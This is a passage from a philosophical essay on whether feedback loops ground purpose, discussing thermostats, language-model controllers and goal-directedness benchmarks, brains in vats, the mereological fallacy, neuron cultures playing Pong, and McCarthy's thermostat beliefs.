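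All three are Turing machines, but only the third resembles a heated room, because if someone erases one of its ten cells, it restores the 1 on its next sweep. The second has a closed loop but holds nothing steady. So the loop between head and tape gives a program something to regulate, but not every program regulates it.

Estrada tries to improve the argument by looking at the machine's internal states. A machine follows a closed path if a series of operations returns it to an earlier state, as when water freezes and thaws. Estrada regards homeostasis as a case of this and concludes that such paths put computers and organisms on an equal footing. But a system can return to an earlier state without correcting for disturbances. A clock's hands return to the same position every twelve hours, but if someone moves them, the clock doesn't correct the change. The cell-flipping machine doesn't correct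 for disturbances either. Closed paths may help explain what makes a system a unified whole, which is Estrada's main concern, but they don't distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't.

### Loops of design and training

Many programs seem to have a purpose even though they receive no feedback while they run. One explanation is that an earlier feedback loop gave them that purpose. *The Purpose of Purpose* identifies purpose with feedback that steers towards a target, and it attributes the apparent purpose of a machine-learning model that runs without feedback to the feedback it received during training. It explains a spoon's purpose similarly, since the spoon contains no feedback loop but the person who shaped it was working towards a target.

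The account of training is accurate but incomplete. When engineers train a model to predict text, they use negative feedback, in which a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. The adjustments stop when training ends, and the model then uses the resulting numbers.

Suppose an engineer trains a small program to set a heater's power using only the outside temperature. After each trial, a training procedure measures the room temperature and adjusts the program, until the room stays at 20 °C in any weather. When it is 5 °C outside, the program sets the heater to 1,500 watts. The engineer removes the room sensor and leaves. Later the owner insulates the walls, which halves the heat loss to 50 watts per degree. At 5 °C outside, the program still sets the heater to 1,500 watts, and the room warms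 toward 35 °C.

The past training loop explains why the program suits the old room and what the program is for. That loop no longer runs, so it cannot correct anything in the new room. Training gave the program a function, but having a function does not mean that the program pursues a goal of its own accord. A spoon also has a function, though it is not as good an example of autoteleology as a thermostat.

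If the engineer came back every month, measured the room and retrained the program, the loop would still be closed, but much slower. Companies that keep revising a model in response to how people use it do roughly the same thing. The loop runs through the company and its customers as well as the model, and observing the model for a single afternoon may not reveal it.

### Answering once and acting through tools

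A language model is a program trained to continue text, and much depends on the equipment around it. Suppose we give one the weather forecast and a room's heat loss, and ask for a heating plan for tomorrow. It can work out that at an outdoor temperature of A °C the heater should supply 100 × (20 − A) watts, which is 1,500 watts at 5 °C and 2,500 at −5 °C. A timer then carries out the plan, and the model does nothing more. The table compares the result with that of the proportional controller in the heated room example.

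| Conditions | Plan made once: room | Closed loop: room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 °C outside, as forecast | 20.0 °C | 18.5 °C |
| −5 °C outside, as forecast | 20.0 °C | 17.5 °C |
| 5 °C outside, forecast was −5 °C | 30.0 °C | 18.5 °C |
| 5 °C outside, as forecast, window open | 15.0 °C | 17.9 °C |

A plan does better than a closed loop when its forecast is right, because a good calculation leaves no offset. It does much worse when something happens that it did not allow for. A system can therefore be very good at reaching an end without regulating anything, so a clever answer is not evidence that the system contains a feedback loop.

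In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), language models serve as temperature controllers. Each of five models had to follow a changing target temperature for about 360 minutes. Every 60 seconds, the model received the current temperature, the temperature of the surroundings and the target. It returned a heater setting, an on or off command for a fan, and a plain-language explanation of its reasoning. In some trials, the prompt also asked the model to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. Two of the models could also test series of actions in a simulator, looking ten minutes ahead, before choosing one.

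This arrangement is a closed loop in the same sense as the heated room, and the same replay shows that sensible reasoning about a goal is no better evidence of regulation than correct subtraction. If we gave a model Monday's temperatures on Tuesday and removed any randomness from its choice of words, it would repeat Monday's explanations of how it was correcting the temperature, even though it no longer affected that temperature.

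The experiment also complicates the argument that the controller has a purpose, which relied on the controller having a set point. Here the set point is a line in each message. Without that line, the same model would have no particular temperature to hold, and with a different line it might write a poem instead. During the task, the goal is in the prompt and the loop, and the model supplies the ability to pursue it.

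Language-model agents act through software tools, mostly on text and files. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, the software around such models breaks goals into smaller ones, calls tools and has the model evaluate its own results. A coding agent might change a program, run its tests, read the error messages and change the program again. The number of failing tests is then a controlled variable, and a faulty test misleads the agent much as the lamp misled the thermostat.

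*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language-model agents with brains. Controlling a body through feedback shaped the brain, and prediction came as a by-product, whereas a language model first learns to predict text and engineers adapt it for control afterwards. According to the paper, the boundary between the model and the surrounding software will probably be a bottleneck for control. If so, the way the model was developed affects how well the feedback loop works but doesn't prevent the loop from closing.

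Even a model that answers only once has some feedback. It produces its text a small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as Turing's tape. If one line of a poem runs too long, the model can shorten the next. This loop can regulate features of the text, such as its length or rhyme, but not the temperature of a room, because the loop runs through the text and not the room.

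### Denials that AI has goals of its own

Several writers deny that AI systems have goals, usually for reasons that have little to do with whether a loop is open or closed. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) argues that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools for people to use, with "no agency or motivations of their own". He blames the users for the risks, since "the robots could not care less". Someone who defends a feedback account of purpose could agree that a thermostat doesn't care about the room's temperature and still maintain that the thermostat regulates it.

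Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms can imitate agency but cannot have it, and so proposes "algorithmic mimicry" as a better name for artificial intelligence. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, objectives and data from people, and always acts on their behalf. Jaeger holds that this would still be true of an algorithm in a robot, and that it is true of a language model even though the model acquires its task indirectly, from a huge body of text.

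Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and even a degree of autonomy, but he objects to calling those purposes their own. He would give the same verdict on a program with a live sensor and on one with a recording, so his argument cannot explain the difference between them. It may still be right about ownership, but it depends on a claim about self-maintenance that needs its own defence. A system may also be pursuing a goal even if that goal came from outside.

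In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the assumption, often shared by enthusiasts and sceptics, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Bateson would have agreed, as would anyone persuaded by the replay. Their view fits the heating experiment well, where the same model either acts as a regulator or only writes explanations, depending on what is connected to it.

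Writers who make feedback the test disagree about how much of it a system needs. The newsletter essay *feedback is all you need* grants a thermostat limited agency because it has one feedback loop, and argues that richer networks of loops bring more. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it senses the effects of its own switching but cannot revise anything in response. A coding agent that changes its approach after a failed test has the capacity for revision that this stricter standard requires.

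The psychologist Michael Tomasello takes a similar view of animals in *The Evolution of Agency*, describing some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them and monitor whether the behaviour is working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI research could learn from the series of increasingly complex forms of agency that evolved on the way to humans. A thermostat uses feedback but does not make informed decisions. A language model that answers once may make something like informed decisions, but it gets no feedback on the result, so it is not obvious from Tomasello's description which of the two is closer to being an agent.

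### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed language models are. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They want to separate it from skill, since a system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Their score is

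(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, which the model can reduce by measuring again and averaging. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose that when measuring is its only task, a model measures accurately enough to reach 16.8 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.2 cm. Its score is the actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

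Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. The other main tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to both plan and build those towers, and to do both without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. While the models were building, one action in five had a random effect, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.

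Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, so at least those three were wrong. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell short of its full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. All eight are now several generations old, so the results may not describe current models.

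The score doesn't show whether a system has a goal in the sense that matters here. The heated room's controller has one ability and always uses it, so it would presumably score close to 1. Several models got full scores on dividing the blocks, but they were given the heights at the start and then stated an answer, so they regulated nothing, like the heating plan. A side test is closer to the control theorists' approach. In it, a tower of 15 blocks collapses during building, and the model can give up or start again. Ranking the models by their persistence in this test gives nearly the same order as the main score, except for the Gemini models.

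Everitt and colleagues left out models with extended reasoning because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A model that does this cuts itself off from feedback, so it runs as an open loop. It writes as if it were measuring and stacking blocks while the actual blocks stay where they are, just as the program went on heating for Monday's weather.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids to a goal, one step at a time, with the whole map in view. It chose worse steps on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal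 in all 100 runs even though about 1 per cent of its steps were not the best available, so it must have recovered from some of its mistakes.

A useless key distracted the model more. Even with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its poorer steps took it towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, it took the route with the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent without a key, though 100 pairs of runs may be too few to establish so small a difference. An observer who saw only these runs might reasonably wonder whether the model had a second goal.

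Arghal and colleagues trained separate decoders on the model's internal activity to find out what it represented. The decoders recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's steps were broadly consistent with that map. This is some evidence for the kind of inner state that Okasha thought might unite goal-directed processes. It is weaker evidence that the goal is the model's own, since the prompt specified which square to reach.

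The grid is also unusually predictable. Every permitted step has its expected effect and only the walker moves, so a model could plan the whole route at the start and follow it without checking the map again. A better test of regulation would move the walker to a different square every few steps and compare a model given the new map with one given a recording of an earlier walk.

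## Whether a brain cut off from its body has purposes

Nobody can record the signals reaching a human brain and replay them later, but philosophers have imagined a similar case. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2012) describes the standard version. Surgeons remove your brain, keep it alive in a vat of liquid nutrients, and wire its nerve endings to a supercomputer, which sends it exactly the electrical impulses it would normally receive from your body. Many people's first reaction is that you would still want breakfast. If so, the case seems to count heavily against the view that purpose belongs only to the whole loop, because the brain looks like a controller without a loop.

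Whether an isolated brain lacks a loop depends on which connections the surgeons cut and what they replaced them with. People treat at least four different situations as one.

### Which loops are open

| Situation | Signals from the senses | Signals to the muscles | Loops that stay closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain with no input or output | None | None | Any inside the brain |
| Brain in a vat with simulated surroundings | From the computer | To the computer | Inside the brain, and through the simulation if the computer responds |
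| Paralysed person who is awake | Mostly normal | Few or none | Inside the brain, and most of those that regulate the body |
| Dreamer | Few get through | Mostly blocked | Inside the brain, and most of those that regulate the body |

A brain with no input or output cannot hold anything outside itself steady, so on the whole-loop view it cannot have the goal of keeping a room warm. It might still have other goals. Nobody knows whether such a brain could think, but suppose it can, and it starts counting down from 1,000 in sevens. It loses its place, notices, and goes back to the last number it is sure of. The lapse is a disturbance, going back is a correction, and the whole loop lies inside the brain. The whole-loop view therefore rules out only purposes whose loops run outside the brain.

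The brain in the vat is less isolated than it looks, because a computer that sends exactly the right impulses has to respond to what the brain does. This closes the loop. When you decide to raise your arm, you normally receive the impulses from a rising arm, and a recording made before you decided could supply them only by luck. If the computer played a recording, you would probably notice within seconds that your arm was not moving as you intended. The heating program, by contrast, had no step that checked whether its output had any effect.

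When you turn up the heating in the simulated house, you change a number in the computer without warming anything. You would say your goal was a warm house, and you never reach it. But your actions keep the signals of warmth steady, and according to perceptual control theory, that is all they did when you had a real house.

Paralysis cuts the loop on the output side. A stroke in the brainstem can leave a person awake and able to hear and feel, but unable to move anything except the eyes. If such a patient is cold, she feels the cold but cannot fetch a blanket. She may be thinking of nothing except getting warm, so it is hard to believe that she lacks that goal, as a strict whole-loop view implies. If a nurse comes in and asks whether she is cold, she can answer with a blink, and the loop closes through the nurse. But she seems to have had the goal before the nurse arrived.

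The dreamer is the least clear case. When someone dreams of running for a train, hardly any signals reach the legs, and the train isn't real. The dream sometimes responds to what the dreamer tries to do, but at other times the platform gets no nearer however hard the dreamer runs. The same brain produces both the runner and the platform, so it is hard to say where the controller ends and its surroundings begin, or whether a loop connects them at all. The sleeper's body is easier to describe. It keeps breathing, and if the bedroom is cold enough, the sleeper will eventually wake and can pull up the covers.

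### Intentions formed before the cut

The patient's wish for a blanket suggests that a purpose can survive the loss of its loop. Suppose you intend to phone your sister at six, and at five surgeons disconnect your brain from your body without at first changing anything inside it. If your brain is in the same state a minute after five as it was a minute before, you seem to still have the intention.

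Someone who thinks purpose depends on the loop can reply that sealing the thermostat's sensor left its controller unchanged too. But your brain is closer to Dennett's enriched thermostat than to that simple controller, because it holds your sister's name, her number and your reason for calling.

The defender's better reply is to separate having an intention from pursuing it. You weren't doing anything about the phone call at one minute to five either. People hold most of their intentions this way for most of the day, and they don't lose them in dreamless sleep. Such an intention is not yet purposeful behaviour, so an account of purposeful behaviour in terms of loops need not cover it. At six o'clock, when you try to call and nothing happens, you are trying without regulating anything.

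It seems right to divide the question here, because the whole-loop view is convincing about regulating but too strict about intending. Even so, the example doesn't show that a brain could acquire a purpose without a loop. You intend to phone your sister because you have spent years talking to her, and those conversations required ears, a mouth and another person. The weaker claim about parts could allow for the cut-off brain's intention by requiring only that a part once belonged to a suitable loop, not that it still does.

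### Whether a working vat would be a body

Some philosophers think the vat example does not describe a brain on its own. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that any vat that worked well enough would be a substitute body. They call this the null hypothesis, meaning we should accept it until someone shows otherwise. Their enactivist argument is mainly about whether consciousness requires a living body, but it also bears on purpose.

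A brain needs more than a tank of nutrients to keep working. Neurons need a constant supply of oxygen and glucose, and active regions need more than quiet ones. In a body, the brain helps to regulate that supply through the heart, lungs and hormones. A vat would have to respond to the brain in similar ways, and so would the computer that replaced the senses and muscles. Equipment that did all this would be doing most of what a body does. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain in such a vat would be an embodied agent in the world.

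The argument works well against anyone who uses a convincing vat to show that a brain alone is enough. It is less clear that the substitute body would share the brain's purposes. A ventilator does part of the work of a patient's body, and she would die without it, but nobody says it shares her plan to write to her son. Similarly, the swimmer needs the water to swim, but the water doesn't share the swimmer's purposes.

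Much also depends on what counts as working well enough. A crude pump might keep a brain active for a few minutes without responding to it. The pump would be a poor substitute for a body, but your intention to phone your sister might last those few minutes. Whether the intention would last is an empirical question that nobody can settle by thought experiment.

### The mereological fallacy

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker have a different objection to crediting brains with purposes. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they complain that neuroscientists routinely describe brains, or parts of brains, as believing, deciding and interpreting. They argue that such words apply to the whole animal, and they call applying them to its brain the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

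They have a large group of words in mind. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, quotes their description of it as a "wide range of cognitive, cogitative, perceptual and volitional capacities". Wanting, trying and intending are all on the volitional side. The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about when it makes sense to say that something has sensations, and for purposes it goes roughly like this:

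1. What gives a word such as "want" its meaning includes what a living creature does when it wants something. A thirsty person asks for water or reaches for a glass.
2. A brain does nothing of the kind. It has no hand to reach with and no mouth to drink with.
3. So nothing would count as a brain wanting water, and nothing would count as its not wanting any.

The third step is the most important. If a cat has just drunk its fill, "the cat wants water" is false. Bennett and Hacker think "the brain wants water" has no sense until someone gives it one, so it can't even be false. Similarly, a football club can win the league but a goalkeeper can't, because individual players don't have places in the league table.

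Dennett and the philosopher John Searle replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Dennett accepted part of the criticism. In 1969 he had himself separated explanations of what a person does from explanations of what goes on in the person's parts. But he denied that scientists must keep to the ordinary use of these words. He considers it a surprising discovery that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, in a simpler form, and he thinks the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. He answers the worry that this puts a little person inside the head by requiring the parts to be less clever than the whole, and their own parts less clever still, down to parts so simple that a machine could replace them.

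Bennett and Hacker can allow people to stretch a word as long as they notice they are doing it. A scientist can harmlessly write that the visual system "assumes" that light comes from above, meaning that it treats a patch with a dark lower edge as a bump. It would be a mistake to then ask what reasons the visual system had for its assumption, or whether someone could talk it out of it. Dennett seems right that stretched words are often useful, but people easily draw conclusions from them that only the ordinary meanings would support, as Bennett and Hacker seem right to point out.

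Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker confuse the way we find out about a mental state with the state itself. We can tell that someone is in pain because he groans and holds his leg, but Searle held that the pain itself is a conscious process in the brain. He had written earlier, in *Intentionality* (1983), that each of us already is a brain in a vat, and that the vat is a skull.

The case of a completely paralyzed patient supports Searle, since she may be in severe pain and show no sign of it. Bennett and Hacker could answer that she is still a human being, the kind of creature that groans in pain when it can. That answer makes their rule consistent with her case, but it doesn't explain why the same pain could not occur in her brain if surgeons removed it from her body. Searle's point works less well for pursuing a goal than for feeling pain, because an action such as fetching a blanket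 can't happen entirely in the brain, as a pain perhaps can.

Bennett and Hacker's argument about the mereological fallacy differs from the argument for the whole loop, though people often mention them together because both are arguments against crediting a part with what belongs to a whole. The two lead to different conclusions about particular cases. The loop argument is causal, and we test it by cutting a connection and seeing what stops. Bennett and Hacker's argument is about the sense of words, so no experiment with a sealed sensor could refute it.

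The paralysed patient has the kind of body their argument requires but lacks the loop that would warm her, so they can say that she wants a blanket, while anyone who holds a strict whole-loop view has to deny it. The heated room has a closed loop but is not a living creature, so on their view "the room wants to be at 20 °C" is at best a figure of speech, whether we say it of the thermostat or of the whole installation. Closing a loop therefore doesn't answer their argument, and pointing out that someone has misused a word doesn't show where the control is.

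### Neurons that played Pong

Biologists cannot experiment on whole brains in vats, but they can grow neurons in a dish and connect them to a computer. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simulation of Pong, the arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). The mouse cells came from embryos, and the human ones from stem cells. The neurons grew on a chip covered with electrodes that could stimulate them and record their activity.

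Eight electrodes delivered information about the ball to the culture. The ball's position along one axis determined which electrode was active, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, carried further information. Activity in one area of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the next ball set off in a random direction.

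The unpredictable stimulation was meant as a kind of correction. Karl Friston, one of the scientists on the team, is known for the free energy principle, the theory that any self-organising system acts to make its input less surprising. If the theory is right, the neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable stimulation, and so begin to hit the ball.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. In 399 sessions, nine mouse cultures and eleven human cultures both produced significantly longer rallies in the later period. Three kinds of control did not: chips with no cells, simulations in which random noise moved the paddle, and living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. The human cultures began worse than the empty chips and ended slightly better than the mouse cultures.

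In a second experiment, of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues changed what happened after a miss.

| Condition | Cultures | After a miss | Significantly longer rallies over time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulus | 27 | Unpredictable stimulation, then a new ball | Yes |
| Silent | 17 | All stimulation stops for the same time, then a new ball | No |
| No feedback | 15 | The ball bounces and play continues | No |

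In the later part of a session, the stimulus group did best, and the silent group did somewhat better than the group without feedback. The cultures without feedback still received information about the ball, but missing it had no consequences for them. Kagan and colleagues call this an open loop and conclude that information alone is not enough for learning. The silent group's results also show that a closed loop is not enough, because a miss changed what those cultures received and they still didn't improve significantly.

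This is good evidence that the feedback a culture receives matters. It is weaker evidence that the feedback must depend on the culture's own activity, because the stimulus group also received more varied stimulation than the others. None of the three conditions separates these two explanations, but a replay would. If each culture received the bursts and noise that another culture's play had produced, the stimulation would be the same but would no longer depend on what the receiving culture did.

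It is also doubtful that the neurons had the goal of hitting the ball. The NESS (2022), a blog, calls Pong essentially a metaphor for what was happening, since the same inputs and outputs could be displayed as many other games. That is a fair point about the game, but the stimulation did depend on the neurons' activity. According to the theory behind the experiment, the culture controlled something like the predictability of its input. If so, a culture that received noise after every hit and regular pulses after every miss should learn to miss.

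### The argument about "sentience"

Critics objected more to the paper's title than to its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, defended many researchers' hostile reaction as legitimate. They questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". In a comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022), one scientist liked the work but described what the dishes did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

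Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that Ashby's homeostat arguably fits too. The reply therefore defends a much weaker claim than most readers of the original paper's title will have understood.

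They also acknowledged leaving out earlier work their critics had pointed to, and there was a good deal of it. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of the field, DeMarse and colleagues had already connected a culture to a flight simulator, where it learned to keep an aircraft's pitch and roll stable.

A later experiment raises a harder problem for the Pong result. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024, *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*) replaced the neurons with a lifeless, water-filled gel. Electrical stimulation quickly draws charged particles in the gel towards the electrodes, and they drift back slowly, so the gel retains a trace of earlier stimulation. The concentrations of these particles controlled the paddle, and the gel's performance also improved over time. Getting better at Pong in a closed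 loop therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neurons. It seems more reasonable to conclude that improvement is a poor test for having a goal than that the gel has one.

### Later work with organoids and cultures

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave a harder task to 16 organoids, small lumps of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells. Each organoid had to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. Stimulation signalled the pole's angle to the organoid, and the organoid's activity pushed the cart left or right. The pole falls unless something keeps correcting it, so the task tests regulation more directly than Pong does.

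The balancing loop was closed in all three conditions, which differed in their training. One had no training signal. In another, the equipment stimulated randomly chosen neurons, and in the third, a learning algorithm chose the neurons based on which earlier choices had been followed by improvement. Training came only after the pole had fallen, and only if the organoid's last five attempts were worse on average than its last twenty. Robbins and colleagues counted a 15-minute cycle as proficient if it passed a threshold that the best random controller reached only 1 per cent of the time.

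| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Neurons chosen by the algorithm | 92 | 22.8% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which announced the published version, gives 46 per cent for the algorithm's training and 4.5 per cent for random training. The two figures seem to come from different experiments. University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* reports more than 45 per cent when organoids received only the algorithm's training, and about 23 per cent when the kinds of training alternated. It is probably fairer to compare 23 per cent with 4.4. After 45 minutes of rest, the organoids' performance had returned to its starting level.

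A fast loop runs through the organoid, the cart and the pole, and a slow one runs through the organoid and the algorithm. The standard of success is in the slow loop, in software that compares the last five attempts with the last twenty. Keith Hengen, a biologist who had no part in the study, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". That fits the slow loop well, since the algorithm did the correcting there, as Ashby did when he trained the homeostat. It is less obviously true of the fast loop, because a proficient organoid kept the pole up for a while by responding to its angle, and no algorithm was training it during those seconds.

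In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) studied the connection between the neurons and their surroundings. The team, from the Honda Research Institute and Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent around a grid of 36 squares in search of food. The cultures received a single number indicating whether the smell of the food was strongest in front, to the left, or to the right or behind. Over more than 4,000 hours, the team tried about 1,300 ways of turning that number into electrical pulses and found 12 with which the cultures consistently learned. Because a few of so many settings would look good by luck, the team ran each of the 64 most promising ones four more times before choosing the 12.

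With those settings, the cultures did better than a standard learning program given the same number of practice steps. But Zhou and colleagues needed months' worth of recorded play to find a few workable codes for one number, while the vat example, in which imaginary surgeons connect a whole brain to a whole simulated world, simply assumes that the impulses are right.

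## When a part is credited with the goal of the whole

Someone who says that a brain wants breakfast, or that a dish of neurons is trying to hit a ball, may be crediting a part with something that belongs to a larger whole. With thermostats, the name alone can lead people to do this. Glanville notes that "thermostat" applies to the whole system, although people often use it for the switch on the wall. It is then easy to argue as follows:

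1. The thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C.
2. The thermostat is the box on the wall.
3. So the box on the wall keeps the room near 20 °C.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first statement is true of the whole system and the second is true of the wall unit. The change of meaning is easy to miss, particularly because the wall unit has a dial that points to 20.

Synecdoche, calling a whole by the name of a part or the reverse, is usually harmless. Sailors know that "hands" in "all hands on deck" means the crew. But fewer people know how a heating system divides up its work, so when someone credits the thermostat with the system's goal, a listener may take the wording literally and look for the goal inside the thermostat.

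### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's reply

The computer scientist John McCarthy deliberately gave the wall unit a goal. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. In his account, when the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace. Since the furnace receives the message, McCarthy must be ascribing the goal to the wall unit, not to the whole system.

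He considers such ascriptions legitimate when they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone understand or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs them to understand a thermostat. But one thermostat may contain a bending metal strip and another an electronic chip, and "it believes the room is too cold" applies equally to both.

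McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water, and another that controlled the furnace to keep the water hot. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. This way of talking helped sort out the possible faults, but asking whether a sensor was reading wrongly or a valve had jammed would have found the fault just as quickly.

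McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this could help with the repair. It seems reasonable to credit the thermostat with this knowledge, since its reading still varies with the room's temperature, but less convincing to credit it with the system's goal, because nothing it does now affects the room.

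In 1980, Searle attacked the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He asked his readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. He also feared that the same reasoning would attribute beliefs to telephones and light switches, and so fail to explain what distinguishes minds from anything else.

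McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He argued that we should ascribe them only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way. He gave the example of telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. He compared simple cases like this to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers just to describe empty sets and sets with one element.

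The reply deals fairly well with telephones and light switches. The candle is a weaker example, because the child could make the same prediction after hearing that the box turns off the furnace whenever the box gets warm. Both men are also talking about the box rather than the whole heating system. Searle makes the idea look absurd partly by picking out the hunk of metal, and someone could agree with him about the metal and still think the whole system has a goal. Searle would no doubt deny this as well, but he would need a different argument.

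### Shorthand, function and pursuit

"The thermostat thinks it's cold in here" can be harmless shorthand for "the sensor reads below the set point". McCarthy writes that the thermostat may believe that the room is too cold, but it need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language.

Other statements about parts are literally true. Many thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, two layers of different metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as it warms. Tugby says the strip's function is to gauge temperature. He also quotes a formula of Nagel's that relates a part's function to a goal. Under this formula, an item i can have the function F, within a system S and an environment E, only if S is directed towards some goal G that F helps to reach or maintain. Here i is the strip, S is the heating system, E is a house in ordinary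 weather, F is gauging temperature, and G is a room near 20 °C. The function belongs to the strip and the goal to the system, so someone who says that the strip is trying to keep the room warm has left out the system and assigned its goal to the strip.

A part can also have a function that it fails to perform. Tugby explains this with the philosopher Christopher Boorse's account, on which a part's function is the contribution that parts of its type typically make. A diseased heart that cannot pump is defective, but a wooden spoon that cannot pump is not, because hearts typically pump and spoons don't. Likewise, the stuck valve in McCarthy's house was defective because valves typically close. We can therefore describe a part's failure without supposing that it was trying to do anything.

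Someone who says "The wall unit is trying to keep the room warm" may be using shorthand or clumsily stating the unit's function. If they mean it literally, they are making a further claim, which we can distinguish from the other two by its predictions. In the last experiment below, the heater can also cool, and an electrician has swapped its wires.

| Claim about the wall unit | Prediction | Experiment | Result |
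| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It "thinks" the room is cold (shorthand) | It switches on the heat whenever its sensor is cold | Hold ice against the sensor | It switches on the heat |
| It measures and switches for the heating system (function) | The system needs it to hold the temperature | Replace it with a fixed switch | The temperature follows the weather |
| It is trying to keep the room warm (pursuit) | It will do something else if its usual action starts to cool the room | Swap the wires | It carries on as before |

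The third prediction fails, so the claim about pursuit is false for a simple wall unit. It might be true for Dennett's enriched thermostat, which could detect the cold air and call an electrician. The claim would predict nothing beyond what the shorthand does if someone defended it by saying that the simple unit is still trying but is too limited to try anything else.

Swapping the wires is a fair test of the wall unit's goal, because the swap leaves the unit as it was and its goal ought to be the same before and after. It is not a fair test of the heating system as a whole. The system would also carry on after the swap, but this does not count against its goal, because the swap turns a system that holds the temperature into one that does not.

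### Parts that regulate something themselves

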